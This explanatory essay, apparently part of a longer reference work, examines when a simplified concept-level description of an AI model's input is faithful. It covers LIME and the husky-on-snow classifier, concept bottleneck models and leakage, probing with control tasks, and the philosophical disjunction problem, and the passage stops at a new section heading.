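# When a simplified concept-level description of an AI system's input counts as faithful

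## What a concept-level description says, and what it can be true of

A concept-level description is a set of claims, in concepts that people understand, about an AI system's input or how the system treats that input. For example, "a dog outdoors" might describe a photograph, "the user is a beginner" a conversation, and "this is a test" a prompt. Engineers and auditors rely on such descriptions because people can't read the numbers a model works with. An image classifier receives a photograph as a long table of pixel values and computes thousands more numbers before it gives an answer. A short description has to leave some of this out. Some descriptions are incomplete but true, while others ascribe properties that the photograph or the model lacks. A description is faithful when it is true to the model, but researchers disagree about which fact about the model it has to match.

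### The husky on the snow

The best-known example is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. To make the classifier learn the wrong thing, the researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its inputs came from an early layer of Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

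The three researchers wanted to know whether people would notice the fault, and whether LIME, the explanation method they were proposing, would help. LIME cuts a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's probability for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the probability from the patches left visible, with most weight on the copies that differ least from the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

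L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, πₓ measures closeness to the photograph x, L is the mismatch between f and g near x, and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. The viewer sees the patches with the largest positive weights. For the husky that came out as a wolf, these patches lay in the snow.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were all correct except for a wolf without snow and the husky with snow. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow or the background. Three independent evaluators read the students' responses and decided by majority whether each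 one mentioned the snow or the background. The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit, and no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

It was also an easy case, since nearly half the students suspected the background before they saw any explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test with 200 participants, a dog-breed classifier and three kinds of explanation, not including LIME. When participants did not know in advance which misleading cue to look for, none of the three helped them find it. Among participants who did know, only one kind showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible cues.

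### Four descriptions of one photograph

Someone might summarize the husky photograph as "a canine outdoors", "a husky", "a wolf" or "snow in the background". Whether each description is right depends on what we check it against: the photograph, the model's internal state, or whatever the model's output depends on.

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list it computes at a layer for a given input is its internal state, or activation, at that layer. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each token has its own list at every layer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "privileged" only for information that a researcher can get from these lists but not by prompting the model.

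A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the input from a model's internal state. They might collect the states for a few thousand photographs, half of them with snow, and train a probe to sort them. If it also sorts new photographs correctly, the states carry information about snow, though the model may not use it.

A feature is a unit or direction that someone has labeled with a concept. A unit is one of the numbers in an internal state, and a direction is a weighted combination of several of them. Statisticians use "feature" differently, to mean any variable that a model receives as input.

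An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see what changes downstream. One example is moving the husky from snow to grass in an image editor and running the classifier again. Noticing that wolves and snow go together in photographs identifies an association but is not an intervention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into contributions from each input variable, warns that most of these methods measure associations that readers then mistake for causal effects.

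With these terms the four descriptions come apart as follows.

| Description | True of the photograph? | True to the internal state? | Names what the output depends on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a canine outdoors" | yes | untested | untested: every photograph showed a wolf or a husky |
| "a husky" | yes | untested | no |
| "a wolf" | no | disputed: it matches the label the classifier gave | no: it is the output |
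| "snow in the background" | yes | yes, at least as information about snow or brightness | yes, or close to it |

The description "a husky" is accurate, meaning true of the input itself, but it does not explain the classifier's answer, because the classifier gave the same label to huskies on snow and wolves on snow. "Snow in the background" explains the answer much better, although LIME returned only patches of pixels and the people who looked at them supplied the word "snow". Even that word may be too specific, since a light background at the bottom of the picture had the same effect.

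The internal state is harder to judge because Ribeiro and colleagues trained no probes. But the logistic regression receives only the numbers from Inception's early layer, so anything its answers vary with must be reflected in those numbers, and snow or brightness evidently is. The numbers might also distinguish huskies from wolves without that distinction affecting the answer, because the regression need not use all the information it receives.

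That possibility occurs in other networks. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. They trained a network only on pictures where bird and background matched, then tested it on all four combinations. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. With the same birds on plain grey, its worst accuracy rose to 94%, about level with a network trained on balanced pictures (94.7%). The network could tell the birds apart, but it often followed the background when the two conflicted. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that a linear layer can read both the bird and the background from one representation.

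This network had started from weights learned on a large, general collection of photographs, which may have supplied the knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder image below. Some of these networks scored 0% on the worst combination, yet a probe could recover the harder image from their last convolutional layer. They needed a probe because a network could still rely on the top half after the digit was blanked out, since an empty patch looks more like a 1 than a 0. The probe no longer worked well when the digit was perfectly correlated with a much harder lower image (a car or a truck). The husky classifier used a much earlier layer than the one these probes read, so the finding shows only what could be true of that classifier.

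Unlike the other three descriptions, "a wolf" is false of the photograph, but an engineer could still properly use it to report how the classifier treated the picture. Whether anything inside the classifier represents a wolf is a separate question, part of the philosophical problem of misrepresentation, which concerns how a state can be about something and get it wrong.

### Omission and false attribution

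A description can omit a property that its target has, or it can make a false attribution by ascribing a property that the target lacks. Any description short enough to read will omit something, so omission alone is not a defect, but even a short description can avoid false attribution.

Neither length nor vagueness distinguishes the two errors. "A wolf" and "a husky" are equally short. A full paragraph that described the snow, the light and the pose correctly but called the animal a wolf would still contain the false claim, and each added sentence could introduce another. "A canine" is vaguer than "a husky" and true, while "a wild animal" is vaguer than "a wolf" and false. A change of wording can introduce a false claim only if it adds a claim. Changing "a husky" to "a dog" or "a canine" adds none, since every husky is both. Changing "a canine" to "a wolf" adds a claim that needs evidence.

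A description can also imply something about what it leaves out. LIME's weighted sum keeps a limited number of patches and sets the weight of all others to zero, so anyone who reads the sum literally will conclude that the other patches made no difference. Similarly, if an empty box on a checklist means "absent", readers will conclude that the input lacks every unchecked concept.

A description that is merely incomplete for one target can be false for another. "A husky" describes the photograph but omits the snow, and it is false if given as the reason for the classifier's answer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same dependence on target in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and withheld body mass index. They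 then divided the credit for its predictions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. One version of the rule breaks the correlations between known and unknown variables, as an intervention would, and it gave body mass index no credit. The other version keeps the correlations in the data, and it gave body mass index credit even though the model never used it.

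Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the disease, and is better off spreading credit over correlated genes. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still treats this as a well-known tension. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) makes a related distinction between how a model simplifies the world and how an explanation simplifies the model.

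Tests of explanations do not always count both omissions and false alarms. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review. They measured recall, the share of those words that LIME named, and found it was above 90%. Recall does not fall when LIME also names words that the classifier ignored. Adebayo and colleagues measured false alarms as well, and found that methods which score each pixel's importance were prone to mark a planted cue as important in models that did not rely on it.

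Both of these studies concern what people may attribute to a model, but models that describe pictures in words also make false attributions, for much the same reason as the husky classifier. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these models still name objects that are not in the picture, partly because certain objects and backgrounds appear together in the training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such misleading cues from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In one, a person walking with ski poles was labelled "skiing". On the 124 original questions, all 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. Because they built the set from one model's errors, and the companies have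 since released newer models, these figures are better evidence that this kind of error occurs than of how often it occurs now.

### Faithful and plausible

A false attribution does harm mainly when people believe it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of an explanation that earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. "The grey coat suggests a wolf" would be a plausible explanation of the classifier's answer, but unfaithful because the animal's colour had no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that the judge may be in the worst position when the explanation is convincing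 but unfaithful.

They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

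By this standard, the result from 25 of the 27 students is evidence that LIME's explanation was plausible. The evidence that it was also faithful comes from the hand-picked training set and the classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is perhaps too strict for cases like this one, where the people judging the explanation had built the fault themselves and knew the right answer, though few users of a large model are in that position.

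They also want faithfulness to come in degrees. An explanation loses information because it approximates the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Grading is sensible, but a single grade does not show whether omissions or false attributions lowered it, and that difference matters a great deal to the judge.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is but do not settle the question. Supporters of five views answer it differently or set it aside. The views are that a description must be true of the input, that it must specify what the model's internal state represents, that it must identify what changes the model's output, that it must match the steps of the model's computation, and that it may be partly false and still explain. The supporters disagree about how specific a concept name the evidence supports, whether a written description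 reflects the model or the describer, and how far anyone can trust a passing result on a faithfulness test.

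## The view that the description must be true of the input

The simplest of the five views holds that a concept-level description must be true of the input, whatever the model does with it. Its main advantage is that people can check whether a description is true. Anyone can look at a photograph and say whether it shows a wolf, whereas few people can judge an explanation of a large model, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. Once annotators have labelled a few thousand photographs, an engineer can compare each description with the labels and work out how often each concept was wrong. The engineer needs no access to the model's weights and can reuse the labels for the next model. People also act on descriptions of the input. For example, a radiologist who reads that an x-ray shows a bone spur wants to know whether there is one.

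On this view, "a wolf" is not a faithful description of the husky photograph, even when an engineer uses it only to report the classifier's mistake. A supporter can reply that the engineer should describe the output instead, as in "the classifier's output was 'wolf'".

### Sound descriptions

The formal version of this view comes from the analysis of computer programs. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, proposed a single framework for several ways of proving facts about a program without following every detail of every run. An analyser might, for example, record only whether each variable is positive, negative or zero. The idea carries over to photographs if a description stands for the set of all inputs that it fits. A map called α takes a set of inputs S to the most specific description that fits all of them, and a map called γ takes a description back to every input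 that it fits. The description is sound if

S ⊆ γ(α(S))

which means that every input in S is still among the inputs that the description fits. For one input x and one description d, the condition is simply that x belongs to γ(d).

Suppose there are only eight photographs and three yes-or-no concepts. (Photographs 3 and 7 come from an indoor ski slope.)

| Photograph | Dog | Outdoors | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
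| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

The actual input is photograph 1, a husky on snow. The description "dog, outdoors, snow" fits only that photograph, "dog, outdoors" fits photographs 1 and 2, "dog" fits photographs 1 to 4, and an empty description fits all eight. Each omission doubles the number of photographs that fit. All four descriptions are sound because they all fit photograph 1, though the empty one is useless.

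The description "no dog" fits photographs 5 to 8 but excludes the actual input, photograph 1. Adding the true claims "outdoors" and "snow" narrows the set to photograph 5, so photograph 1 is still excluded. Further claims can only shrink the set, so the only way to fix a false claim is to withdraw or correct it.

If readers take a blank to mean "no", an omission becomes a false attribution: on that reading, "dog, outdoors" fits only photograph 2.

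A sound description can also lose a pattern. The most specific description of photographs 1 and 4 together is "dog", which fits 2 and 3 as well. In photographs 1 and 4, there is snow exactly when the dog is outdoors. A classifier could easily exploit this pattern, but a list with one entry per concept cannot express it.

Whether an omission matters depends on the property that someone wants to prove. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to that property. Suppose a checker must stop every photograph with snow in it and works only from descriptions. Given "dog, outdoors" for photograph 2, which has no snow, it has to raise a false alarm, because the description is incomplete and also fits photograph 1, which does have snow. Given "dog, outdoors, no snow" for photograph 1, it lets through a photograph that it should have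 stopped, because the description is false of that photograph, or unsound in Cousot's terms.

Program analysts define α themselves and can prove that it is sound. Nobody can do this for a neural network that assigns concepts to photographs, because nobody has a definition of "dog" in terms of pixels. An engineer can instead take a sample of labelled photographs and count how often the description is true of the photograph. A low error rate on a sample is much weaker than soundness, and it depends on the sample and the labels.

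### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such descriptions into the model. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer as f(g(x)), where g predicts a score for each named concept from the input x, and f computes the answer from those scores alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer was a grade for the severity of arthritis. For 11,788 photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer was one of 200 species.

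Training requires a label for every concept as well as for the answer. In what Koh and colleagues call joint training, a single procedure adjusts f and g together to minimise

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i and cᵢⱼ the true value of its concept j. L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, and the researchers connect it to g only afterwards.

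The concept predictions were accurate, with about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for probes that read the attributes off an ordinary network. The joint model's final answers were slightly less accurate than the ordinary network's on the birds (19.9% misidentified, compared with 17.5%) and slightly more accurate on the x-rays.

A user can also correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predictions with true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In most of the bird models the scores have no fixed range, so the researchers overwrote a score with the 5th percentile of its training values for "no" and the 95th for "yes". *There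 Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same rule as current practice.

The 3% figure is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled "black wings", they gave every crow that label. The labels therefore describe species, and a model is marked correct for predicting black wings even when a branch hides the wing.

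Some newer models use no human concept labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model list concepts for each class, then had an object detector search each training photograph for the concepts on its class's list. They count any concept the detector did not find as absent. If "snow" is not on the list for "husky", a photograph of a husky on snow is labelled "no snow", and a model that reports snow there counts as wrong.

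### Leakage

An accurate concept score can mislead even when the labels are perfect. The concept is either present or absent, but the score can take any value in between, so training can encode information in the score that helps predict the answer but isn't covered by the concept's name. This is called leakage.

Suppose a bottleneck model sorts wolves from huskies using a single concept, "snow", and the following four kinds of photograph are equally common.

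| Photograph | True value of "snow" | Score for "snow" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf on snow | 1 | 0.9 | wolf |
| husky on snow | 1 | 0.7 | husky |
| wolf on grass | 0 | 0.3 | wolf |
| husky on grass | 0 | 0.1 | husky |

If an engineer rounds the scores at 0.5, the concept is correct for every photograph. The presence of snow doesn't help distinguish wolves from huskies, because half of the snowy photographs show each animal. But the exact scores do, because 0.9 and 0.3 occur only with wolves and 0.7 and 0.1 only with huskies. A flexible enough f can therefore classify every photograph correctly from a description that amounts to "snow" or "no snow". If an auditor changes the snowy husky's score from 0.7 to its true value of 1, it becomes closest to the wolf's 0.9, so f will probably misclassify the photograph.

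Koh and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they gave the concepts very little weight in training (λ = 0.01). Substituting the true concepts then slightly increased the model's error on x-rays. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious possibility, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers this, so the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

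Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i, with true value cᵢ, predicted score ĉᵢ and correct answer y, concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the wolf example the score carries one bit about the answer, the true concept carries none, and H(y) is one bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, since the score for "snow" could also carry information about "outdoors".

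The researchers compared equally accurate models to show that concept accuracy does not detect leakage. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, two models each had concept and answer accuracies of 1.000. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. One model still performed as well as a final stage trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below that level. The two models differed only in λ (0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second), and both leakage measures distinguished them.

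Concepts-task leakage correlated significantly with this loss of accuracy in all eight test settings, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Correlations for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new measure did worst on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the set, although medicine is where its authors most want to use it. They also found that giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but removed it only when the model passed on plain yes-or-no values.

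*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes another measure, which compares how well the learned concepts and the true concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts least correlated with it. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also proposed a measure and tested it mainly on synthetic data. They found that its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

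A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measures of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which has more room for extra information because it represents each concept by a list of numbers. ProbCBM had the highest score, 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts a direct route from the image to the answer as leakage, and by that definition ECBM would hardly appear free of leakage.

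The concept names can even become irrelevant to the answer. Shi and colleagues point out that if the concept layer is large enough, an engineer can fill it with random weights and still train a final layer that gives accurate answers, because the final layer can undo the random mixing. Checking the scores against labels would immediately expose this problem, which checking only the answers would miss.

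### The wrong region and the wrong meaning

A concept score can also be right because of a part of the picture that doesn't show the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used methods that trace a score back to the input and found that the predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. If majority voting gives every crow the same 112 labels, a network that recognises a crow by its beak can fill in the wing colour without using the wing. Adebayo and colleagues found that tracing methods can raise false alarms, so this evidence needs support from the network's behaviour.

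Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. But about 7% of the bottleneck models' concept predictions were wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs, which suggests that the background had affected the concept scores too. Koh and colleagues had warned that a model that has learned the wrong cue can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

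Reasoning shortcuts are a different failure, in which a model gets the right answers from concepts that have taken on unintended meanings. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) cites Marconato and colleagues (2023) for shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. Suppose the rule is that the answer is "yes" when exactly one of "dog" and "outdoors" is true, and the training data label only the answer. A network that always gets both concepts backwards will still answer correctly every time, because reversing both doesn't change whether exactly one is true. If someone reuses the concepts with a new rule, say "yes" when both are true, the network will wrongly answer "yes" for a cat indoors.

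Comparing the scores with concept labels exposes a reversal like this one immediately, which counts in favour of the view. The same comparison would miss leakage, because the scores in the wolf example agree with the labels on every photograph.

### How the choice of labels changes the explanation

Most models have no bottleneck, so researchers explain them after training by running them on a collection of photographs with concept labels and looking for a relationship between the labels and the model's output. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the explanation depends on the collection. They explained one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two labelled collections, ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103). Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of concepts to predict the network's answer.

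For an ice hockey arena, the top concepts from ADE20k were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while those from Pascal were plaything and road. For a cornfield, ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, and Pascal gave tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. Some explanations agreed better, and "bed" came first for bedrooms in both. A second method, which labels individual units with concepts, gave very different labels with the two collections for 60 of the 123 units compared. A third, TCAV, finds the direction in the internal state that corresponds to a concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two collections were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Each direction still detected its concept fairly well.

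Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two collections contain different photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Even if every label in both collections were true of its photograph, the explanations of the same network would still differ. True labels therefore do not determine a description of the model. The researchers recommend using a collection that resembles the model's training data, but they admit that few labelled collections exist.

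They also questioned whether the model could have used the concepts. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed and infers the bedroom, which is hard to believe if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. So they trained simple classifiers for the concepts on the internal states of a standard image network and scored them by average precision, adjusted as if every concept and scene were equally rare. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird data it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in the explanation of bathrooms all scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. All five concepts for kitchens were also harder to recognise than kitchens, and each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept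 that was harder to recognise than the scene.

This is good reason for suspicion but not proof. The scene network might respond to faint signs of many objects without being able to identify any one of them reliably. The concept classifiers also use a different network's internal states, though Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they tried states from a scene network. The bird figures look far worse than the 3% error that Koh and colleagues reported for the same kind of attribute. But Koh and colleagues trained a whole network on majority-vote labels and counted wrong yes-or-no predictions, which is a much easier standard when most attributes are absent from most birds.

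Finally, they tested how many concepts people could handle. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them either ten example images per class or an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Those given an explanation ticked the concepts they could find in each picture, and the ticks determined which of four scenes the explanation favoured.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted correctly |
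|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example images | n/a | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The concepts gave people little advantage over example images, and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32, whereas the methods they reviewed use between 112 and 1,197. Even 32 may be too many, since recognition had already dropped at 16. The results also weaken the claim that anyone can check a description against a photograph, because people missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even with a list of eight.

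With good labels and a short list of concepts, people can establish that a description is accurate, but not that the model relies on any concept in it. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts a bird's attributes and its species side by side, with no path from the attributes to the species. It misidentified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than any other model they tested, yet overwriting its prediction for wing colour could not change the species it predicted. To find out whether the network relies on wing colour, someone would have to change the wing's colour in the photograph and see whether the predicted species changes.

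## The view that it must say what the model's internal state represents

On the second view, a description is faithful when it gives the content of the model's internal state, whether or not that content is true of the input. A description that matches every label on a photograph can therefore still be unfaithful. "A wolf" is false of the husky photograph, but it would be faithful to the classifier if something inside the classifier represented a wolf. The main difficulty with this view is saying when a list of numbers represents anything.

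### Reading a property off a state

The least demanding answer is that a state represents a property if someone can read the property off it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding describes how a probe tests for this. A probe for snow gives one probability to "snow" and another to "no snow". Its loss on a photograph is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the average loss small. The probe succeeds if its average loss on new photographs falls below some threshold.

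A successful probe puts a floor under the information in the states. If Z is the property and h the state, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state. If half the photographs show snow, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.87 has a loss of 0.2 bits, so the states carry at least 0.8 bits about snow.

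A failed probe proves much less, because the state may hold the information in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina in *Use and usability*, a review of how different fields use the word "representation". The signals leaving the eye carry information about which object is in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. A researcher can always try a more powerful probe, but that probe may compute the property itself from a state that holds little more than a copy of the input.

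### Controls on probes

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can do well at tagging words by learning that the state for "walk" goes with the tag "verb". Its accuracy would then show only that the state identifies the word, not that it represents the word's grammatical role. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control for this problem in language models, using part of speech as their main example.

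In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. A probe that succeeds must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real tags and 90% on random ones, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate on real tags, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 7 points, compared with 26 for the second. The second probe therefore gives better evidence about the model.

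Hewitt and Liang found differences of this kind in ELMo, an early language model. Probes with hidden layers had very low selectivity at the settings researchers usually chose, while linear probes, which only weight and add the numbers in a state, had fairly high selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but substantially less selective, so the choice of measure also affected which layer looked best.

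Later papers questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task looks nothing like natural language, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best method for solving it only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the model's states, which also accounts for the effort of extracting the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. Success on a control task therefore depends partly on the model's states, so selectivity does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

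Researchers still use the measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the property, and low selectivity as leaving the question open. The survey is right about low selectivity, but it overstates the evidence from high selectivity, given the result from *Probing via Prompting*.

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore removed a property from the states of BERT, Google's language model, and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network had the same gap between the information it contained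 and the information it used.

To remove a property, a researcher can train a linear probe for it and then delete the component the probe reads from every state. Another probe may still find the property, so the researcher repeats the two steps until no linear probe succeeds. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, may also delete other information, so Elazar and colleagues compared its effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

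A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found that in two of its three cases the random deletions affected the main task more than the targeted ones, which makes it hard to attribute any drop in performance to the loss of the property. The problem disappeared with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Models altered by either method also recovered more of their performance when the researchers restored the property's correct value, as one would expect if little else had been removed. The older results are therefore better evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses than of how much any one property mattered.

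### Why information is not enough

Suppose a unit in an image model responds to horses, and also to a cow standing in a field at night. Correlation does not justify calling the second response a mistake, as an engineer who has labelled the unit "horse" will want to do. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 400 show horses, 50 show cows at night and 550 show other things, and that the unit responds to exactly the first 450. The unit is right on 950 photographs if it is treated as a detector of horses, and on all 1,000 if it is treated as a detector of "a horse, or a cow at night". Anyone who picks the label that fits best will always choose the longer one, under which the unit is never wrong.

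Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske, the best-known defender of the idea that a state means whatever it reliably indicates, took up the difficulty of misrepresentation in 1986. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces the disjunction problem to Jerry Fodor's work of 1987. Fodor also pointed out that a state correlates with every stage of the causal chain that produces it. A "dog" state correlates with dogs, with the light they reflect, and with the image on the retina, so correlation alone does not determine which of these the state means.

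Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If a cell represents whatever its activity correlates with, each of these cells represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture, all at once. They also consider a person wearing glasses that swap left and right. Her visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet at first she reaches to the wrong side. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where things are, but the amount of information it carries gives no basis for saying so.

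Larger models may make the problem worse. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' (2024) claim that models become more alike internally as they grow because they all come closer to the structure of reality. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) replied that larger models also offer more chances for accidental correlations between internal states and target properties, and found that many of the similarities disappeared when they allowed for this.

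### Content from function

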